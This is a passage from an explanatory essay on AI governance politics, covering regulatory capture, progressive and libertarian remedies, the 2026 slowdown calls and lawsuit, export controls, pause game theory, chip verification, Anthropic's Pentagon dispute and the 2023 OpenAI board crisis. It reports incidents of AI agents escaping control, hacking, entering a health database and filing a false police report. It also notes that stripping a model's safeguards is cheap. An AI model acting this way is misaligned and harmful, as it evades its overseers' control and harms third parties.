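Green argues in *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026) that hype is harmful because it concentrates power and resources in the AI industry and leaves the public with little say, whether or not it describes AI accurately. Green therefore thinks teaching people how AI works would not be enough, and wants them to organise against the industry instead.

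### What one study of capture counted

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to catalogue the ways AI companies influence the rules that govern them. They met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, reviewed research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, and produced a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories.

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
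|---|---|---|
| Influence on knowledge and public debate | 10 | Funding research, exaggerating what AI can do, playing down its harms |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Ignoring a law, misinterpreting it, retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political donations |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting technical standards without other interested groups |
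| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who move to companies or own a stake in them |

They then applied the list to 100 news articles and found 249 instances of the mechanisms. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, each around an international AI summit. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none of the mechanisms.

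The total depends heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters reports. The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for 35, then settled the differences by discussion.

The definition of capture is also broad. It includes breaking copyright law, which a company can do without influencing any regulator. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much capture occurs or whether these mechanisms change policy, but they still want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Carpenter and Moss want proof that an industry moved policy away from the public interest. By that standard, the study is more useful as a list of possible forms of influence than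 as evidence that capture has happened.

The study by Birhane and colleagues also gives little support to the claim that companies use extinction talk to control regulation. It found arguments that seemed to justify regulatory capture in 49 articles and grouped them into 11 recurring types. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles), that it creates red tape (15%), and that countries must protect their national interest. None of the 11 was about extinction. The articles predate the 2026 calls for a slowdown, so companies may have changed their approach since.

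### Why progressives and libertarians want opposite remedies

Critics on the right and left describe Anthropic in almost the same terms. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic Armageddon*, a conservative opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes a similar charge. On the left, The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* portrays Amodei as an ordinary chief executive who wants "to write his own rules". The same magazine labelled Noah's article on AI "Regulatory Capture".

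Libertarians and progressives disagree about where a company's power comes from. Libertarians, following Stigler's theory, think a company needs the state to keep out its competitors, so a weaker agency gives it less to capture. Progressives think large AI companies already have great power through their money, data and computing. A company can fund university research, dominate technical standards or threaten to withdraw a service from a country without help from a licensing agency. If the agency disappeared, the company would still have that power and would face fewer limits on it.

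In August 2023, Accountable Tech (2023), AI Now and the privacy group EPIC published a plan for regulation that wouldn't depend on trusting companies. AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* sets out three principles:

- Officials should begin by vigorously enforcing existing laws.
- New rules should be clear and easy to administer.
- Companies should have to prove that their systems aren't harmful.

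The plan also calls for a strong federal privacy law and antitrust reform. Ben Winters, who co-wrote it, told CyberScoop that it was meant to reverse the assumption that companies can be trusted to regulate themselves.

Clear rules could reduce the risk of regulatory capture. If a law forbids employers to use AI that claims to read workers' emotions, lobbyists can try to stop it or win exceptions. But once it passes, they have less to negotiate than they would over a safety test that officials need the industry's help to design. Putting the burden of proof on companies would also help an agency that knows less than they do, because it could refuse a product until it saw good evidence.

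But that last principle, like licensing, favours large companies, and someone still has to judge the proof. Antitrust enforcement might limit the damage to competition. But the models by Armstrong and Gan suggest that more competitors can make a race to build dangerous AI riskier. Progressives who want both smaller companies and slower development would therefore need a public rule that binds every company.

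### Replies to the slowdown calls of September 2026

When Amodei called for slower AI development in September, Altman and Musk responded favourably. Karpf thought Amodei was sincere, but pointed out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public, and that the proposals would require the whole industry to adopt practices Anthropic already had.

Karpf objected most to a plan for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argued that an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. An evaluator who earned as much as the staff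 would probably depend on the same investors. Karpf compared the arrangement to the relationship between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

This is a good objection to evaluators whom a company invites and can dismiss, but it is weaker against evaluators whom a public body pays and assigns. Anthropic's later plan for evaluators without financial ties to the company partly answers it. Karpf himself preferred stronger public enforcement. He cited Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

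Other critics suspected that the companies wanted to coordinate for their own benefit. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow down, possibly harming paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). A slowdown required by law would avoid much of this problem, because the companies wouldn't need a private deal.

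Progressives were divided over the danger itself. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, regretted that policymakers "who should know better" were accepting a Big Tech narrative. Three days earlier, the left-wing magazine *The Nation* had published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in which Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

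In Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group's director, Evan Greer, said that people can't really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say", but should believe their warnings that the technology is dangerous. Greer wanted strict regulation to address both past and future harm. Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* (2026) reports similar appeals to lawmakers to listen to independent experts.

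Greer and Amodei could agree about the risk and still disagree about who should write the rules. Greer and Bender both distrust the companies, so their disagreement is mostly about AI.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's Unfair Competition Law. They asked a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. As of mid-November,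 the claims were untested and no defendant had filed a response.

The plaintiffs quote the companies' leaders at length. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction". Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%, which covers more than extinction. The plaintiffs write that the defendants "are not wrong" and that independent experts support the defendants' claims.

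In 2023, AI Now and its partners cited industry leaders' warnings of extinction mainly to show that those leaders were lobbying privately against accountability while calling publicly for regulation, and didn't argue that the warnings were right.

The suit is therefore a real change in what some consumer advocates are prepared to argue, but it is limited evidence of what progressives believe about the danger. The plaintiffs need a serious danger to justify such a drastic order, and quoting the defendants helps them because a company that denies the danger has to contradict its own chief executive. The coalition also includes people who already worked on AI safety, so it doesn't represent progressives in general. Four days after the filing, the notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, still criticised leading Democrats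 for getting closer to "'AI safety' grifters".

Recent accidents probably made the change easier. The plaintiffs begin with the escape and hacking by hundreds of OpenAI's agents in July, which OpenAI took days to discover. They also cite agents that entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. People who care mainly about present harm can object to these events without accepting any forecast about superintelligence.

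### Whether a motive makes a warning false

A company's motive affects how strong its warning is as evidence, but it doesn't make the warning false. If someone puts the chance that AI is catastrophically dangerous at 10%, the most cynical view of executives is that they would be equally likely to warn about it, say 90% likely, whether or not the danger was real. Their warning would then be no evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall. If executives would be half as likely to give the warning when there was no danger as when there was, the estimate should rise to about 18%.

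Other evidence is therefore needed to settle the question. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor in Montreal, gives similar warnings. A wish to sell chatbots is a poor explanation for either man's warnings. The July incident is also hard to dismiss as marketing, because it harmed another company.

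A progressive can reply that academics aren't fully independent either. Birhane and colleagues describe how companies pay for research, control the computing it needs and employ people who also hold university posts. But industry money usually raises suspicion about findings that help the industry. To use this argument against Hinton and Bengio, a critic must first show that extinction warnings help AI companies more than they hurt them.

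Companies' lobbying is mixed evidence that they use extinction warnings mainly to obtain rules that protect them. If they did, they should seek strict rules fairly consistently, but they have often lobbied against such rules. AI Now answers that companies want credit for supporting regulation in general while they resist the laws that would hold them to account.

This answer predicts that companies will support rules that cost them little and oppose expensive ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* describes a case that fits. Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years but argued for transparency laws first and stricter rules later. California's transparency law, SB 53, passed almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT, so the stricter rules could easily have come too late. Amodei's later support for government power to block models fits the prediction less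 well, unless Anthropic expects to pass the tests more easily than its rivals.

According to the plaintiffs, Anthropic also warned in its share registration filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. The advertising theory doesn't explain this warning well, because the filing is supposed to inform investors rather than attract them. But companies have a different selfish reason for such statements, since disclosing a risk can protect them if investors sue later.

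Green gives the better progressive reply, which is that even a true warning can help the people who give it gain power. Karpf similarly accepts that Amodei means what he says but still doesn't want him to design the rules. This is a sound reason to keep companies from controlling regulation, but it doesn't establish how strict the regulation should be, which depends partly on whether the warnings are true.

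### When progressives distrust the government too

People who want strong public regulation have a problem when they distrust the president who would oversee it, as many Democrats now do. Events in 2026 gave them specific reasons for distrust. According to an article listed by the Economic Security Project, the Commerce Department used contested export-control powers in June to make Anthropic shut down its two most capable models worldwide three days after their launch, and the models stayed offline for 18 days. Officials can use such powers to prevent a disaster, but also to punish a company that has annoyed the president.

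One answer is to rely on the states. In September, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called recent misbehaviour by AI agents a warning shot (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). An article on the National Education Policy Center's website cites a precedent from the late 19th century, when Texas and Ohio took Standard Oil to court and Midwestern states limited railway charges before federal antitrust law had much force.

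Federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. Amba Kak of AI Now testified to Congress in May 2025 against a ten-year ban on state enforcement of AI rules. The federal government can also pressure states without passing a law. Trump officials urged Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

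Another answer is to go to court, and the November suit is the most ambitious attempt so far. Private groups can sue without the president's permission, and a judge has to give reasons that a higher court can review. But the judge may know little about AI, and a case can take years while the companies release new models.

Independent agencies are meant to combine expertise with some protection from politics, but that protection can be limited. In 2025, Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners of the FTC, which Karpf wants to be more aggressive. AI Now's first principle has a similar weakness when it relies on federal officials, since an administration can choose not to enforce the laws it inherits.

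In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) go further and propose public ownership. They argue that both companies began as safer alternatives to corporate AI and then gave in to the same market incentives. Public ownership would remove investor pressure, but it would put the models under a president whom many progressives distrust, unless Congress gave the new body real independence.

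Hanley and Rao look for a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". The case for waiting depends on when the danger comes. Suppose a progressive thinks a licensing agency has a 70% chance of being good under one party and a 20% chance under the other. If the parties hold power equally often, the average is 45%, just above the 43% at which licensing became worthwhile in the earlier model with a 10% risk. But a progressive who expects the most dangerous systems before Trump's term ends in January 2029 has to use the 20% figure, and so has more reason to work on state laws and lawsuits.

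## National security: trust in the state, distrust of rivals, and the demands of a pause

Progressives who distrust the president can turn to state governments and the courts. People with a national-security outlook worry most that a hostile government will get the most powerful AI first, and they think neither the states nor the courts can deal with that danger.

They trust their own country's security agencies and distrust foreign governments. In the earlier licensing model, doubts about the home regulator lower *c*, the chance that it is good. Doubts about rivals lower *r*, the share of the risk that even a good regulator can remove, because a law passed in Washington doesn't bind a developer in Beijing. At a 10% risk and *H* = 2, Ana supported licensing with a result of +1.9. If she decides that most of the danger comes from abroad and lowers *r* from 0.5 to 0.2, her result falls to −0.2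 and she opposes the law, although she trusts the agency and fears AI as much as before.

People can also hold one of these beliefs without the other. Someone may be sure that China would cheat on a treaty and still fear what the FBI would do with AI surveillance.

### Export controls

Export controls require very little trust in rivals, because rivals don't have to agree to them. The United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of these chips, and very few companies can make them.

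But a Chinese company could still rent chips in another country's datacentre. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in datacentres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers.

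Supporters of these controls still have to trust the government that runs them. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Someone who distrusts China could reasonably worry that a president will trade the controls away. Officials can also use export powers against American companies, as the Commerce Department did when it made Anthropic shut down two models in June 2026.

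### Government-led development

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government-led project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them. He expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence by about 2027 or 2028, probably through partnerships like those it has with defence contractors. He also thought a long lead would make AI safer, because a country one or two years ahead, rather than one or two months, would have time to fix a dangerous model. Aschenbrenner had little faith in government efficiency, but he preferred a state with courts and a chain of command to a start-up whose chief executive would answer to almost nobody.

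In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI that matches or beats people at every mental task.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals wouldn't simply watch such a project succeed. A government that expects to fall permanently behind has a strong reason to sabotage the leader, for example through cyberattacks. This objection could persuade even someone who trusts the Pentagon completely.

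In December 2026, private companies still train the leading American models. Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025, but it applies AI to scientific research and isn't a programme to build superintelligence. A more modest option is to leave development with companies but require better security. Amodei proposed in June that the law should require companies to strongly protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), test that protection with regular break-in attempts, and cooperate with the government against the most capable attackers.

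### Limits on Chinese open models

Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published an investigation into American companies that use these models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the coding tool Cursor. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees also examined whether American policy does enough to offer a cheap domestic alternative.

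The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

The comparison fits only partly, because a company that has downloaded a model can run it on its own computers and Beijing can't switch it off. The committee's concern about dependence applies mostly to later versions. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committee also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss.

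The report's 12 recommendations are not law. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including an American open-weight programme, a record of the AI components in a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

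These measures would reduce dependence on China, but they would do much less about misuse, because criminals won't follow American purchasing rules. The committee reports that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars. The committee also describes recent break-ins at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

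### When distrust alone prevents a pause

A pause requires more trust in rivals than any of these policies. The table shows a simple choice between pausing and racing, with invented payoffs. Each cell lists the value to the United States first and the value to China second.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

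Both countries prefer a joint pause to any other outcome. A country that raced while the other paused would do worse, because it would still face the danger from its own AI. If each were certain that the other would pause, neither would want to cheat.

Suppose the United States thinks there is a 60% chance that China will keep its promise to pause. Pausing is then worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, while racing is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, so the United States races. If China has the same doubts, it races too, and both end up with 2 instead of the 4 they would each get if both paused. Distrust alone is enough to prevent an agreement that both wanted. Pausing is the better choice for each country only if it thinks the chance that the other will keep its promise is more than two-thirds. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt.

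If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the countries face the same prisoner's dilemma as the AI companies, and even complete trust in the rival won't produce a pause.

How much a leader values racing alone depends largely on what they believe about AI. A leader who expects superintelligence to escape everyone's control would rate it below 4, and one who expects to control it and dominate the world would rate it above 4. So a general who refuses a treaty may distrust China, or may think AI is safe enough for the race to be worth winning.

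### What verification can and cannot replace

Verification lets a country rely less on its rival's promises. Suppose inspectors have some chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to end its pause, after which both race and get 2 each. If that chance is 50%, cheating on a country that pauses is worth 2.5 on average instead of 3, and being cheated is worth 1 instead of 0. The next table shows how sure each country must then be that the other will comply.

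| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Trust needed if racing alone is worth 3 | Trust needed if racing alone is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 11% |

Good inspections could make a pause possible between governments that expect each other to cheat. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles worked roughly this way, and the United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside each other's missile plants. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining.

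AI chips are easier to monitor than germs because large training runs need thousands of them, housed in buildings that use a lot of electricity. A registry could record each chip when it leaves the factory. A trusted server could then estimate the chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

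Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing, because a datacentre allowed to serve customers could secretly train a new model. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a copy of the model's weights. Inspectors could later check these copies against the training the company reported.

Chip tracking does not detect progress that needs few chips. If better methods cut the computing needed for a dangerous model by two-thirds every year, a run that takes 30,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in three years. Inspectors would then have to search many more buildings. Researchers can also look for better methods without a large datacentre. The registry would also be missing any chips smuggled before it began.

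Inspections also can't guarantee a response, because somebody must decide that the evidence is good enough and accept the consequences of acting on it. People who most trust their own security agencies may be the least willing to admit foreign inspectors, who could learn military secrets while looking for hidden training runs.

A pause would also give a government considerable power over its own citizens, including the power to search companies and close datacentres. Foreign inspectors would help guard against a secret American military project, because they would have every reason to expose one. They would have much less reason to care whether the president exempted friendly companies or investigated unfriendly ones. Courts, Congress and clear limits on the enforcing agency would have to prevent such favouritism.

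### Whether slowing down alone would slow China

Some supporters of pacing think the United States could begin without a treaty. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced research to steal. Chinese developers learn from American models partly through distillation, training one model on another's answers.

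The House report gives this argument some unexpected support. The committee found that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models by developers who used false accounts to collect the models' answers. The chairs conclude that America should stop the copying and compete harder. But if they are right about the copying, faster American progress also speeds up China's.

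The main objection to a pause is that the United States would lose its lead. Suppose Chinese companies are six months behind and the United States halts development for a year. They can still copy the best existing American model, so they might catch up in six months at their usual speed. If they then move at half speed because they have no newer model to copy, they finish the year three months ahead of the United States, rather than six months behind as they would have been without a pause.

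Yet in this example the world's most capable model makes only three months' worth of progress during the year, instead of twelve. Someone who mainly fears that AI will escape control could count this as a success, while someone who mainly fears Chinese power would call it a disaster, even if they agreed on every number and on how far to trust Beijing. Better protection against copying would help with both fears, and so would a slower pace instead of a full halt.

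Lifland and colleagues want domestic limits to lead to international ones, and they consider how much each limit relies on officials' judgement. One option would require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety work that they publish. Auditors could check this without deciding which research counts as safe. In the long term, they prefer to limit the total risk a company may create, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. They concede that this limit is harder to protect from a malicious or incompetent government, because risk estimates are subjective.

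### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government's treatment of Anthropic raised this concern. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history of the dispute. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

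In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new contract that would permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that these threats conflict, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

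Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance'* (2026). In court, the Justice Department defended a narrower ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the department said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

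Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March. The government then removed the labels and took steps that let its employees keep using Claude, as PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports. In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The Pentagon had at first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company had no access to the model once the Pentagon was running it. The government's only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that it couldn't trust the company.

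The federal appeals court in Washington reached nearly the opposite result under the other law. On 25 September it upheld the Pentagon's label by two votes to one (Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's support for AI regulation, and that the president and the defence secretary must weigh such risks. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at a hearing in May, the two judges in the majority had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the supplier were reason enough for the label. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the Pentagon's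 action "a spectacular overreach" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

The judges disagree partly because nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, so a buyer has to rely on tests and on its opinion of the developer. The House chairs make a similar argument against Chinese models. Their argument is stronger because the developers of those models answer to a rival government, whereas the Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and given it a Top Secret clearance.

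On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. Unless the court changes the result, the label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in their military work, even though Anthropic has joined the White House Accord.

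### The state as a customer and an owner

Anthropic trusts the American government in some roles and not in others. It supports chip export controls, let the Pentagon use Claude for cyberattacks and wants officials to have the power to block dangerous models. But it wouldn't rely on the government's promise to use Claude lawfully in surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Some people with national-security careers also took Anthropic's side. The court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from former heads of the armed services, retired senior officers and former senior national-security officials. The libertarian Cato Institute supported the company too. The former officials' briefs show that people can spend their careers defending the state against foreign rivals and still object to how it uses its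 power at home. Those who signed the supporting briefs did not necessarily all agree with Anthropic's limits, since some may have cared more about free speech or fair purchasing rules.

Hegseth replied that unelected executives shouldn't have a veto over military operations. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Aschenbrenner wanted the state in charge of superintelligence for a similar reason. But a contract that allows all lawful uses protects citizens only as well as the law does, and Congress wrote most surveillance law before AI could analyse everyone's data at once.

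In a government-owned project, no outside company could refuse a use of the model. A company's ability to refuse is a fairly weak protection, since the Pentagon found another supplier within hours. Amodei wants stronger protections, including a requirement that autonomous weapons respond to court orders and legislation. Supporters of a state-run project would need protections like these even more, because judges often defer to the president on national security, as the appeals court did in September.

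## Company self-governance, from the 2023 OpenAI board crisis to outside auditors

People who don't want the state to control frontier AI have to rely more on companies to restrain themselves. OpenAI had one of the most ambitious arrangements for this, a board with the legal power to put safety before profit. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days.

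### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to make sure advanced AI benefits humanity. Donations couldn't pay for the computing it needed, so in 2019 it created what it called a capped-profit company, which could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company. Its directors had a duty to the mission rather than to investors, and OpenAI warned investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

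By November 2023 the board had six members, any four of whom could dismiss the chief executive. Altman, company president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were policy researcher Helen Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora.

### Altman's dismissal and return

- Friday 17 November: Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft heard about the decision only just before the public did.
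- Saturday 18 November: OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal wasn't a response to wrongdoing or to the company's safety practices. Investors began pressing for Altman's return.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.
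- Monday 20 November: More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed too, and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.
- Tuesday 21 and Wednesday 22 November: Late on Tuesday in San Francisco, already Wednesday on the East Coast, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined.

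The employees had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, might have collapsed. Many probably also admired Altman, or resented a decision that nobody would explain to them. One can't tell from the number of signatures which reason mattered most.

### What later evidence added

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. It also found that worries about product safety or the pace of development hadn't caused the dismissal. OpenAI never published the full report, and the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the deal that brought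 Altman back.

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner gave examples the board had withheld at the time. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor answered that the WilmerHale review had already settled the question of safety. Both could be right, because directors can dismiss someone they no longer believe without having found a dangerous product. But if they couldn't believe what he told them, they would also have trouble judging whether the products were safe.

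The most detailed account comes from Sutskever, who testified under oath in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the evidence came from Murati, and he hadn't checked some of it with the other people involved. He hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal, and he thought the board had rushed and lacked experience. His testimony is fairly persuasive because much of it reflects badly on him.

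### Rival conclusions about the board

One conclusion is that a legal power to stop a company has little effect when everyone the company depends on can leave. No court overturned the board's decision, but Microsoft could offer the staff jobs and computing power and already had rights to use OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued their work there. This view fits the concerns of people who distrust market incentives, including many progressives and supporters of binding rules. If they are right, a law would have to cover Microsoft as well as OpenAI to keep the work from moving to Microsoft.

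People who trust companies more can blame the directors, who gave no convincing reason, didn't warn their largest investor and misjudged their own staff. A board that had prepared its case and published its evidence might have won. On this view, the remedy is a better board, and the episode is little evidence about self-governance in general. Sutskever's testimony supports the criticism of the directors, but a safety measure isn't very strong if it works only when its operators make no serious mistakes.

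Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and called for government regulation. Their conclusion fits the views of people who already expect public bodies to do better than private ones, as well as Aschenbrenner's case for a government-led project.

Libertarians can draw nearly the opposite lesson from the board crisis. In this view, four unelected directors nearly destroyed a successful company, and employees, investors and a competitor stopped them, which is roughly how competition is supposed to restrain bad managers. This is reassuring about safety only if employees and investors would also abandon a company for being reckless.

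The crisis can't settle this disagreement, because it was a single case and the board was trying to remove its chief executive rather than stop a model. A much better test would be a case in which a board blocked a profitable model, explained the danger, and then faced the same threats from employees to leave.

### OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's trust

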